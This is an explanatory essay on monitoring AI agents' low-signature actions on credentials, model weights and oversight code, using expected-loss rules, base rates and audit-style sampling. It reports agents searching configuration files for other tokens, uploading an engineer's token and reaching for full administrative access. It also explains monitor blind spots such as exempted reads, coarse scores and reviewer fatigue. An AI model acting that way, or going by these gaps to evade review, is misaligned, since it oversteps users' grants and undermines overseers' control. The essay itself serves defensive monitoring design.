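# Monitoring AI agents for small actions on critical assets

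## Why small actions on critical assets are hard to monitor

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and calling other software. Companies give agents work that lasts for hours, much of it programming, and the person who assigns it seldom watches each step. A monitor is a system that reads an agent's actions and decides which to flag, block or send to a person for review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, note that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Developers want monitors because they cannot guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and in the agent incidents of 2026, some did not.

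Suppose that a coding agent deletes four thousand files from a scratch folder, then reads one small file that holds a signing key. A signing key is a secret used to create signatures that other systems accept as proof that something is genuine. The deletion fills the screen with output and looks alarming, but if the folder really is scratch, rebuilding it takes a few minutes at most. Reading the key leaves one line in a log, changes nothing on the disk, and looks just like what the agent does whenever it publishes a new version of the software. But if the key leaks, the damage could extend to every system that accepts its signatures.

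How much harm an action could do is separate from how suspicious it looks, and some monitor builders already grade harm on its own. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic had a model grade sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, on a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, because the user can undo it and nobody else notices. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and neither score depended on how dramatic the command looked.

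People under time pressure tend to judge commands by how dangerous they look. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of the commands that read credentials and configuration files. They also blocked a harmless deletion of a build folder 45% of the time. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than in any real workplace, so the rates do not apply outside the game. The difference between the two kinds of threat is more informative, because players saw both under the same conditions.

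The key in the example is a critical asset, meaning something whose misuse would cause large losses. Reading it is a low-signature action because it looks so much like ordinary work that a monitor gets little evidence of whether it is harmful. Actions on critical assets are often low-signature, because everyday work frequently depends on the most important assets. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the potential harm from an agent's error grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task. But an agent needs access to be useful, so its owner can't remove all of it.

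### Scarce review and rare harm

A monitor can't investigate every time an agent reads a key, because the review budget is limited. This budget is the number of actions that people or costly monitors can examine in a given time, and agents exhaust it quickly. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* observes that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or several run in parallel.

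How useful that review time is depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions of a given kind that are harmful, and on false positives, which are harmless actions that the monitor flags. Tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a monitor approves or blocks actions in the user's place, show how the two interact. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. The monitor let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted (about nine actions, so the percentage is rough).

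If one action in ten thousand were harmful, a rate chosen only for illustration, a million actions would include 100 harmful ones. A monitor with those error rates would flag 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless actions. Only one flag in fifty would be correct, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 68 hours to review them all. That person would never see the 17 harmful actions the monitor missed. Counting flags also ignores how much damage each action could do, since deleting scratch data and reading a key each count as one flag. This is why theorists rank actions by expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

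Low-signature actions are even harder to monitor because they give almost no evidence of harm, so a sensible estimate of their harmfulness stays close to the base rate. If one key read in ten thousand is misuse, a monitor should rate an ordinary-looking key read as almost certainly harmless. That rating will be right for 9,999 of the reads and will miss the one that is misuse.

Human reviewers seem to learn the same lesson and stop looking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company also paid for a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers, in which the researchers replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They caught the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.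 Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have cared more if they had been working on their own code. Wauters's players did far better on blatant commands, perhaps because a third of what they saw was dangerous and they were looking for it. Limited review is central to AI control research, which studies how to use AI models safely on the assumption that they are untrustworthy.

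### Credentials, model weights and oversight code

A credential is anything that proves to a computer system that its holder has permission, such as a password, an access token or a signing key. Reading one takes a single command, and the reader can then do whatever the credential allows. The best-documented example of the harm this can cause involves human hackers, not AI. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a group that investigators link to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that admit users to their email. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's checks, the key gave the group access to essentially any account on the company's Exchange Online service. The hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more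 than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but could not tell the Board how or when it had happened. It is therefore unknown whether the key was stolen in a single read, but the case shows how much access one credential can give, and that its owner may never find out when it was stolen.

Agents routinely need credentials to install private packages, query databases and publish software, so a monitor that flagged every use would be useless. Anthropic therefore exempts standard credential flows from auto mode's block rules. But its internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that met a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness. Opening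 a configuration file is ordinary in programming, but the first agent's search was wrong because the tokens might have belonged to another task. A monitor cannot determine that from the command alone. It also needs information about what the user asked for and what each credential is for.

The State Department's security team faced a version of this problem in June 2023. The alerts that exposed the intrusion showed activity that could have passed for normal, and the rule that triggered them had produced false positives before. The team rated the event as moderate but investigated anyway, and Microsoft learned of the intrusion as a result.

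An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold its abilities. Developers restrict what users can do with a model and monitor how they use it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out that a person with a copy of the weights can run the model without the restrictions or monitoring. Such a person needs only computing power and the model's general design, which the weights might reveal. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

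Legitimate work also uses model weights constantly. Engineers load them to serve customers, training runs save new versions, and evaluators fetch copies to test. An agent that helps with AI research may start such jobs many times a day, and a proper transfer may differ from a disastrous one only in where the files end up. Anthropic's engineers had the same problem with source code, where a routine transfer to a team's private repository would be a leak if the repository were public. They now have auto mode check whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

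The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so copying them moves a lot of data even if the command that starts the copy is short. RAND expects this size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Most uses of weights also do not require unrestricted read access, so a developer can keep them on secured servers and let most staff and agents use the model through an interface that resists copying. Legitimate reads of the weights then become rarer, which makes an unusual one easier to spot. Developers cannot restrict access to credentials in quite the same way, because agents usually have to present them somewhere in order to work.

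Oversight code is the software that logs, monitors, restricts or grades what agents do. A one-line edit to it can do no immediate damage but still cause harm later, because it changes what people can find out afterwards. If the edit stops a log from recording one type of event, every later event of that type goes unseen, whether or not anyone intended it. Yet engineers often edit this code for routine reasons, such as a noisy log, a threshold that triggers too many alerts, or a test that fails because somebody renamed a field. Turning down a noisy log and turning off a useful one can be nearly the same change, and a reviewer has to know what the log was for to tell them apart.

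Auto mode's default rules treat some of these edits as harms in their own right. They block an agent from disabling logging or changing its own permission settings, under a heading about making a system harder to monitor or defend. The rules are evidence of what Anthropic worries about more than of how often agents make such edits.

### Blocking, later review and logging

A monitor can block an action before it executes, send it for review afterwards, or only log it.

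Blocking is the only response that prevents the harm outright. But every action the monitor checks, even a harmless one, has to wait, and each false positive interrupts useful work. Auto mode reduced these interruptions by checking in two stages. A fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check of the actions it flagged cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false positive typically requires one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a person.

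The designers also exempted whole classes of action from the check to save effort. File reads skip it because they cannot modify anything, and edits inside the project folder skip it because people can review them later in the project's version history. This is sensible for most programming but suits critical assets less well. A read can still be the harmful step, and reviewing an edit to oversight code later helps only if someone does it before the edit takes effect. Auto mode does check for some actions that might follow, including scans of credential stores and attempts to send data outside.

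Real-time monitoring has gained support since the incidents of 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of evaluations as one of three changes that the UK institute promised after agents misbehaved in its own testing.

Reviewing actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but it takes reviewers' time and allows harm to occur before they reach the action. How much harm varies greatly by asset. An owner can cancel a credential, but not a copy of a model's weights. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, the hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, but by then they had been inside some mailboxes for at least six weeks. An engineer can restore a deleted line of logging code in seconds, but not the records that the system failed to keep in the meantime.

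Logging alone is the easiest response, since it takes storage but nobody's attention. However, it protects nothing until someone has a reason to look, and by then the right log may not exist. The State Department could write its alert rule only because it had bought a premium licence, without which Microsoft did not provide the necessary log. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard that the intrusion may have begun before the date Microsoft published, because standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. A log's reliability also depends on the code that writes it, so anyone who relies on logging alone has to guard that code more closely than the rest of the code.

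## Theory of weighting actions by probability and possible loss

The decision to review an action comes down to comparing two costs. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss it would cause, r the chance that a review prevents the loss, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the owner of the system loses p × L on average. With one, the owner pays c for certain and still loses p × L × (1 − r) on average, because reviews sometimes fail. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to compute the expected cost of each option and take the lowest. Reviewing is the cheaper option when c + p × L × (1 − r) is less than p × L, and that simplifies to:

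p × L × r > c

The left-hand side is the average loss that a review would prevent, so it is also the most that the review is worth.

The term r depends on whether a reviewer can recognise the harm and act in time to prevent it. If the review starts after a copy of a model's weights has been exfiltrated, r is close to zero, however large L is.

Security researchers reasoned this way about intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for break-ins, long before there were AI agents to monitor. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues compare the damage from an attack with the effort of responding to it. An attack that gains full control of a machine gets 100 points for damage and 40 or 60 for the response, so the system responds. A scan that only gathers information gets 2 points for damage and 5 or 7 for the response,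 so the system just logs it. This comparison assumes that the alarm is correct, but most actions that a monitor of AI agents has to rank are probably harmless.

Dividing both sides of the rule by L × r gives the break-even probability, c / (L × r), above which an action is worth reviewing. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls such a threshold an economic quantity because the same detector has to accept more false alarms as the stakes rise, so its designers need to be able to reset the threshold. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), which studies language models that review code, adds that a change in costs should change the threshold but not the probability. A monitor that reports a higher p because it was told the asset is valuable counts L twice, since L already lowers the threshold.

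*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simple model in which an agent's actions are all alike and review always works. The best policy in this model is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. But if errors spread through later unreviewed actions, the best policy for an agent whose expected harm per action is a third of the review cost is to review about a fifth of its actions rather than none.

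A team with a fixed review budget has to choose which actions to review. The best order is by p × L × r / c, the expected loss prevented per unit of cost, and reviewers work down the list until their time runs out. Six ten-minute reviews that each prevent $1,000 of expected loss are better than a one-hour review that prevents $3,000, because they prevent $6,000 in the same hour. If all reviews take equally long and work equally well, this order is the same as ranking actions by expected loss. If some actions that pass the break-even test still go unreviewed, a larger budget would prevent more expected loss than it adds in cost.

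### Estimating the probability of harm

Bayes' rule gives p from the base rate and the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that an action is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. For rare harms, odds and probability are almost equal, so evidence with a ratio of 10 raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 100,000. Evidence that is equally common among harmful and harmless actions has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability. Most of the evidence about a low-signature action has a ratio close to 1.

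People often judge evidence without considering how rare the harm is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick people.

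Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that each day produces a million audit records and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. A detector that flags all the intrusive records and only one in 100,000 harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, but only 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects 70% of the intrusive records, which Axelsson considered more realistic, the figure is 58%. At one false alarm per thousand harmless records, about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector flags every intrusive record. In this example, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

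Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring such a detector. No one had yet run experiments on security staff, but studies of power station and factory operators suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Axelsson acknowledged assuming the base rates and treating all intrusions alike. The second simplification matters here. When 2% of alarms are real, a reviewer clears 49 false ones for every real one, which is well worth doing if the average intrusion costs $10 million but not if it costs $500.

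The same calculation applies to a monitor of AI agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode blocked 83% of overstepping actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, so a block multiplies the odds of harm by roughly 200. That is strong evidence, though about 500 times weaker than an alarm from Axelsson's imaginary detector. When auto mode lets an action through, the odds fall only by a factor of about six, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a block.

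### One deletion and two key reads

Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs $50 and prevents the loss half of the time. One agent conspicuously deletes a large folder, with a 2% chance of destroying $5,000 worth of somebody's work. Another agent reads a signing key that would cost its owner $10 million if it leaked. The chance of misuse is 0.1% if the agent's task doesn't need the key, but one in a million if the agent is publishing a release and has to sign it. The rule gives the following results.

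| Action | p | L | Value of review (p × L × r) | Decision when c = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy deletion | 2% | $5,000 | $50 | Breaks even |
| Unneeded key read | 0.1% | $10 million | $5,000 | Review |
| Routine key read | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $5 | Skip |

The unneeded read is one-twentieth as likely to be harmful as the deletion, but reviewing it is worth a hundred times as much. A monitor that ranked actions by suspicion alone would wrongly put the deletion first.

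The two reads produce the same log entry and differ only in the task. A mismatch with the task raises p from one in a million to 0.1% only if it is a thousand times more common among misuses than among proper reads, for example if it appears in half of all misuses and in one of every 2,000 proper reads. If agents often opened keys they didn't need, perhaps out of thoroughness, the mismatch would raise p much less.

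The break-even probability for the key is $50 / ($10 million × 0.5), or one in 100,000. The routine read, at one in a million, is well below that. But if one routine read in 10,000 were misuse, reviewing each one would be worth $500, and the owner should check them all. The decision therefore depends on telling these two probabilities apart, and most people think of both as "almost certainly fine".

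Monitors probably can't make that distinction. A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about one in 100,000 of the actions it rates at one in 100,000 turn out to be harmful. Checking this takes a very large number of labelled actions. Even if testers examined 300,000 key reads and found no misuse, they could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 100,000. Anthropic's test samples for auto mode were far smaller. They were large enough to compare versions of the product, but not to check probabilities this low.

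Many monitors can't express probabilities this low. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model score the risk of agents' actions in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Read as a percentage, the lowest score above zero is 1%, a thousand times the key's break-even probability. The scorer in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) labels everything from 0 to 0.3 "low", and its scale mixes how likely harm is with how bad it would be. Seven defences compared in the same paper flagged between 37% and 90% of harmless cases on a benchmark of agent tasks.

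The labels are also uncertain. Turan asked a language model to judge 125 agent actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, but a monitor can't be calibrated to one in 100,000 when a third of the labels are disputed.

Some researchers do estimate probabilities this small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs that a model produces between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. At those rates, running the model and counting takes too much computing. However, the frequency of a particular output is much better defined than the probability that a particular key read is misuse.

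Ranking actions is less sensitive to errors in p than applying a fixed threshold. If a monitor overstates every probability tenfold, the order of the list stays the same. But a monitor may well estimate p accurately for deletions and badly for reads of keys, which changes the order. The owner of a critical asset therefore needs some protection that doesn't depend on p.

Narrower access is probably the most dependable, because it reduces L. If the key could sign only test builds and a leak would cost $100,000, the break-even probability would rise to one in 1,000, which testers can realistically check. Agents don't always choose the narrow option. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control before auto mode stopped it.

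Another option is to require approval before any agent touches the asset, whatever the monitor's score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that risk scores must not replace fixed, non-negotiable rules, and that they should decide when an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or more logging. Similarly, *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, scores the target's sensitivity separately from the command's danger and uses the total to route actions to closer review, but hard rules can still decide the outcome. Auto mode is also meant never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Human approval works best for assets that agents seldom need, because people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

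The owner can also check a few routine reads at random, so that each has some chance of review even if the monitor rates it as harmless.

### Putting a value on an asset

The loss L must also be estimated. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) sets out a method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After settling on a procedure, an organisation identifies the activities its goals depend on, then the systems those activities use, then the components of those systems. At each level, analysts ask what would happen if an activity, system or component stopped, slowed down or did something unintended. They record the severity as a rank, such as low, moderate or high, or as a measure, such as lost time or money. Finally, they work back up from the components to find parts that several systems share and controls that protect critical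 parts.

The rule multiplies a probability by a loss, so the loss has to be a number rather than a label such as "high". Lee and colleagues warn, however, that attempts to put a precise figure on every cost usually mislead, and they recommend comparing relative magnitudes. An order-of-magnitude estimate is a sensible compromise. The break-even probability changes a hundredfold depending on whether a leak would cost about $100,000 or $10 million, and an engineer who knows the system can often tell which is closer. The difference between $8 million and $12 million hardly affects which actions anyone reviews.

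The NIST method works less well for credentials. Paulsen and colleagues advise that a component should generally not rank higher than the most critical system it supports. This makes sense for a part whose failure would stop those systems, but it can badly undervalue a credential, because a thief can use one credential on every system that accepts it. If a token opens forty systems and a breach of each would cost $250,000, the estimated loss is $250,000 based on the most critical system alone and $10 million based on the sum. With the same review costs as before, the break-even probability is one in 2,500 for the first estimate and one in 100,000 for the second.

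The sum is usually more accurate for credentials, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed. It can be too high if the systems hold the same data, or if the owner would cancel the credential before anyone could use it on all of them. The NIST method allows for the sum, because NIST suggests recording how much a shared component matters to each project it supports. Analysts who value a credential also have to count what it opens indirectly. A password for a minor server may be worth more than it seems if the server stores the password for the main database.

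Oversight code has very little value of its own, but it affects r for everything it monitors. Suppose reviewers use a log to prevent $20,000 of expected loss a week, and nobody would notice for ten weeks if the log stopped recording. An edit that disables the log then has an L of about $200,000. Paulsen and colleagues give related advice, telling analysts to identify the controls that monitor critical components and to reconsider how critical a component is if nothing monitors it.

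Model weights are harder to price. The cost of training the model is a starting point, but it doesn't account for what a thief could do with a copy.

NIST also advises organisations to give a high score to only a reasonably small number of components, and suggests that a long list probably includes some that are not truly critical. This advice is sound for a monitor, because if every asset had a high L, the ranking would depend on p alone.

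### Adding and multiplying risk scores

Most security teams use risk scores instead of dollars and probabilities, and how they combine the scores makes a large difference. Suppose a monitor gives up to 10 points for how suspicious an action looks and up to 10 for how important the asset is, then adds them. The noisy deletion might get 8 + 2 and the unneeded key read 1 + 9, so both would total 10, although the second deserves a hundred times as much review. Every routine read of the key would also get at least 9 points, however harmless. Multiplication avoids this because a very small p can offset a very large L.

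Adding points does work if the points are logarithms. If each extra point means ten times the probability or ten times the loss, adding the points multiplies the probability by the loss. The designers have to keep to that meaning, but people who assign points from 1 to 10 rarely think in powers of ten. Anthropic's harm scale puts a leak of all the company's source code at 10 and a production deletion at 7. Going by the ratio of those points, the leak would be less than one and a half times as bad, which would be an odd conclusion.

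Splunk Enterprise Security, a product that companies use to search their logs for attacks, combines both methods in what it calls risk-based alerting. It scores an event by multiplying its impact by the analyst's confidence that it is a threat, so an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70, both out of 100, give a score of 56. This score is an expected loss on a scale that stops at 100. Risk factors then adjust the score for the user and machine involved. Splunk applies additions before multipliers, so a base score of 5 with additions of 5 and 6 and two doublings becomes (5 + 5 + 6) × 2 × 2 = 64. It then sums the scores for each user or machine and offers an alert that fires when the total passes 100 within 24 hours.

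The ready-made factors, which customers have to switch on, add 5 points if the user is a contractor and multiply the score by 1.5 for an administrator or a critical destination. By Bayes' rule, a fact about the user should multiply the odds by the same amount regardless of the other evidence, but adding 5 points doubles a score of 5 and barely changes a score of 80.

The multipliers have the right form but are very small. Splunk's ready-made searches assign scores from 20 to 100, a fivefold range, and the factors for an administrator and a critical destination together extend it to about elevenfold. The losses in the example of the deletion and the key differ by a factor of 2,000. A critical machine raises an event's score from 56 to 84, which is still too low to trigger the alert by itself, while a test server in Splunk's documentation reaches 480 because one search keeps finding personal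 data on it. Summing scores is reasonable when the events carry separate losses, since expected losses add up. But with such a narrow range of weights, whatever generates the most events tends to get the highest total.

There are good reasons to keep weights small. A multiplier of 2,000 on a wrongly labelled machine would outweigh everything else, and Splunk tells customers to check that their lists of assets and users are complete before relying on risk factors. Splunk's *Isolate user behaviors that pose threats with risk-based alerting* describes a fictional analyst whose team is too small to track which accounts are dormant, shared or used only by software. A company like that may do better with a short list of critical assets and large weights only for those.

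### Flooding reviewers with legitimate accesses

Large asset weights can fill the review queue with people and agents doing their jobs if the monitor's scores are too coarse. Suppose agents read the signing key a thousand times a day. Reviewing every read would cost $50,000 a day and prevent an average of $5,000 in losses. Under the weighting rule, each routine read is worth only $5 of review, because the possible loss is multiplied by p. But if the monitor can't give a score below 1%, a routine read appears to be worth $50,000 of review and outranks everything else in the example. If the monitor rounds the score down to zero instead, reviewers never see a key read.

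Flooding the reviewer with actions also reduces r. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. The actions were deliberately difficult, and the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't show that they do. Professional testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is stronger evidence of tiring.

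Reviewer fatigue adds to the cost of a pointless review. If one more routine item in the queue takes two percentage points off the chance of stopping misuse in the unneeded key read, that item costs $200 in lost protection plus $50 for the reviewer's time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and each level of risk. Automated rules then handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people review those that are irreversible or high-impact.

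Routine key reads fall between those groups, since each is very unlikely to be harmful but the harm would be hard to undo. The best remedy may be cheaper review. A read that is worth $5 of review doesn't justify $50 of an engineer's time, but a script that matches each read to a scheduled release may cost less than a cent, and a language model that compares the read with the agent's task might cost a few cents. People would then review only the unmatched reads, for which p is far higher. A cheap check is worthwhile only if it still catches misuse, so r has to be measured. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing human reviewers by slipping known-bad items into the queue and counting how many they catch, and this test would suit scripts and models equally well.

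## Theory of sampling actions by the value at stake

Auditors have long faced a similar problem. A company may record millions of transactions a year, and its auditors have time to examine a few hundred. They start with whatever looks wrong, but they also pick items at random. The US standard on audit sampling is *AS 2315*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. Under this standard, auditors use what they know about likely errors to plan their tests, and sampling is most useful for items they have no special knowledge about. Low-signature actions are items of this kind, because a thousand ordinary reads of a signing key give a monitor no basis for singling one out.

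### Why auditors select at random

Random selection can also show how common a problem is. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses for federal audits, describes sampling as a way to reach a conclusion about all the items, including untested ones. If auditors choose items in a way that doesn't represent the whole, GAO forbids them to project the results to the untested items.

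The same restriction applies to suspicion scores. If reviewers examine the 100 most suspicious of a million actions and find ten harmful ones, they still don't know the rate among the other 999,900. If they also examine 1,000 of those at random and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% are harmful. About 3,000 actions could still be harmful, but before the random check the reviewers had no upper limit. The PCAOB had the same difficulty with its inspections of auditors. Whitehouse (2015) reported that the board was considering choosing some inspections at random, and that its chairman, James Doty, wondered whether this would better show how widespread audit deficiencies were.

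Some monitors of AI agents choose which actions to audit only by how suspicious they look. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), fixed rules select the actions that a language model audits more closely. One rule matches when sensitive data enters an agent's context and data then leaves the system. This filtering saves a lot of computing, but an action that matches no rule is never audited, so the audit results can't be used to estimate how much the rules miss. Sending one in every hundred unmatched actions to the same audit would make that estimate possible.

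A random sample has to be large if the problem is rare. If a share f of all items is bad, the chance that n random checks include at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this relation to plan audits in which AI researchers must explain work that AI did for them. For a 99% chance of finding a failure, auditors need 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail and 90 if a twentieth would. At one failure in 10,000, they would need about 46,000. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine random selection with signs of risk, especially when failures are uncommon. Auditors may drop an audit chosen for signs of risk if their preparation reassures them, but they must complete every randomly selected audit. Otherwise, the random sample would gradually fill up with suspicious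 cases.

Giving every action the same chance of being audited wastes most of the effort on trivial ones, because agents touch scratch files far more often than signing keys. Auditors, nuclear inspectors and election officials have each dealt with this by basing an item's inclusion probability (its chance of being selected for audit) on its value.

### Monetary-unit sampling

In monetary-unit sampling, an auditor samples individual dollars from an account and examines the whole item that each selected dollar belongs to. An invoice for $50,000 is therefore fifty times as likely to be selected as one for $1,000. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) still includes example documentation for the method.

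Take accounts that total $10 million. The auditor can tolerate errors of up to 2%, or $200,000, and wants a 95% chance of finding something wrong if the errors are that large. When 2% of the dollars are wrong, a random dollar is sound with probability 0.98, and n random dollars are all sound with probability 0.98^n. The auditor needs this to be at most 5%:

0.98^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 149, and a common shortcut, dividing 3 by the error rate, gives 150. With 150 selections, the auditor picks a random starting point within the first $66,667 and then takes every 66,667th dollar. A $100,000 item is always selected because it is larger than the gap between selected dollars. A $1,000 item has a 1.5% chance of being selected.

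Suppose the accounts consist of ten invoices for $200,000 and 8,000 for $1,000. If one of the large invoices is fictitious, an auditor who draws 150 invoices with equal chances has a 1.9% chance of picking it. With 150 selections, monetary-unit sampling always picks it, and about 120 of the selections still fall among the small invoices. If 200 of the small invoices were fictitious instead, also worth $200,000 in total, monetary-unit sampling would pick at least one of them about 95% of the time.

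The PCAOB tells auditors to examine any item they judge too risky to leave to a sample, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable amount. The scheme in this example automatically selects any item that could contain an error that large, because the gap between selections is a third of the tolerable error.

The method works badly for items that are worth more than their records show. According to a 1988 report from the US National Academies, the method assumes that every error is an overstatement no larger than the recorded amount. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, an audit software guide, recommends it for data in which overstatements are more likely than understatements and no item has a value of zero. A $500,000 debt that the company recorded as $1,000 has a 1.5% chance of being selected, the same as a debt that really is $1,000. A debt recorded as zero, or not recorded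 at all, is never selected.

An inventory of critical assets can have the same gaps. A team might value a test server's token at $1,000 and overlook the systems that the token gives indirect access to. If the team then samples agents' actions by value, it will mostly review actions on assets it already knew were important, and will probably never learn of the mistake.

Giving every asset a minimum value partly solves this problem with few extra selections. At one selection per $66,667 of value, valuing each of 10,000 neglected assets at $100 instead of zero adds $1 million to the total and 15 selections to the sample. Each of those assets would have a 0.15% chance of selection. But if a tenth of them were badly undervalued, the 15 selections would include at least one of these about 79% of the time, and the team would learn that its list of values needed correcting.

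A minimum value can't help with assets that are missing from the inventory. The PCAOB advises auditors to look for omitted items in a different source that would include them. For example, they can search later cash payments for unrecorded debts and shipping documents for unrecorded sales. The equivalent for agents might be a login server's record of every credential presented, or a network's record of outgoing transfers. Reviewers would sample entries from those records and check whether each asset involved appears in the inventory.

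Even a complete list of actions may not include enough detail about each one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows that an agent called a database, but not what the agent requested or what the database returned. When auditors can't examine an item they selected, the PCAOB has them consider whether their conclusion would change if that item were wrong. Reviewers of agents could do the same with actions they can't reconstruct, because skipping those actions would make systems with worse logs look safer.

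### The nuclear inspectors' formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its inspectors can't measure every container in a plant, so a 1982 manual gives them a formula for the number to check:

n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

Here N is the number of similar containers in a group, and x is the average amount of material in each. M is the goal amount, which is the loss the inspectors want to detect, and β is the acceptable chance of missing that loss. The result, n, is the number of containers to check, rounded up.

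A thief must empty M/x containers to collect the amount M. If inspectors check a share n/N of the group, they miss any particular emptied container with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all of them with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^(M/x). Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

For plutonium, M is 8 kg. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that this is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive device. With 100 containers and β = 0.1, inspectors have to check 44 if each container holds 2 kg, but only 14 if each holds 0.5 kg. A thief would have to empty four of the larger containers or sixteen of the smaller ones, and inspectors are much more likely to find an empty container when there are sixteen. If each container held 8 kg, the thief would need only one, and inspectors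 would have to check 90.

The formula is approximate because it treats the chances of missing each container as independent, although inspectors never check the same container twice. As a result, it can slightly overestimate the number of checks needed. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation needs either the same number of checks or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards. For the 0.5 kg containers, 13 checks would be enough.

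The acceptable chance of a miss also depends on the material. Geist gives a required detection probability of 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are more directly usable in weapons, and 50% for low-enriched uranium. In Geist's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies with 5.2 kg of uranium-235 each, and the goal amount is 75 kg. A thief would need 15 assemblies to reach that amount, so checking five gives a 50% chance of finding a theft. A company could likewise require a higher detection probability for misuse of its model weights than of a test database.

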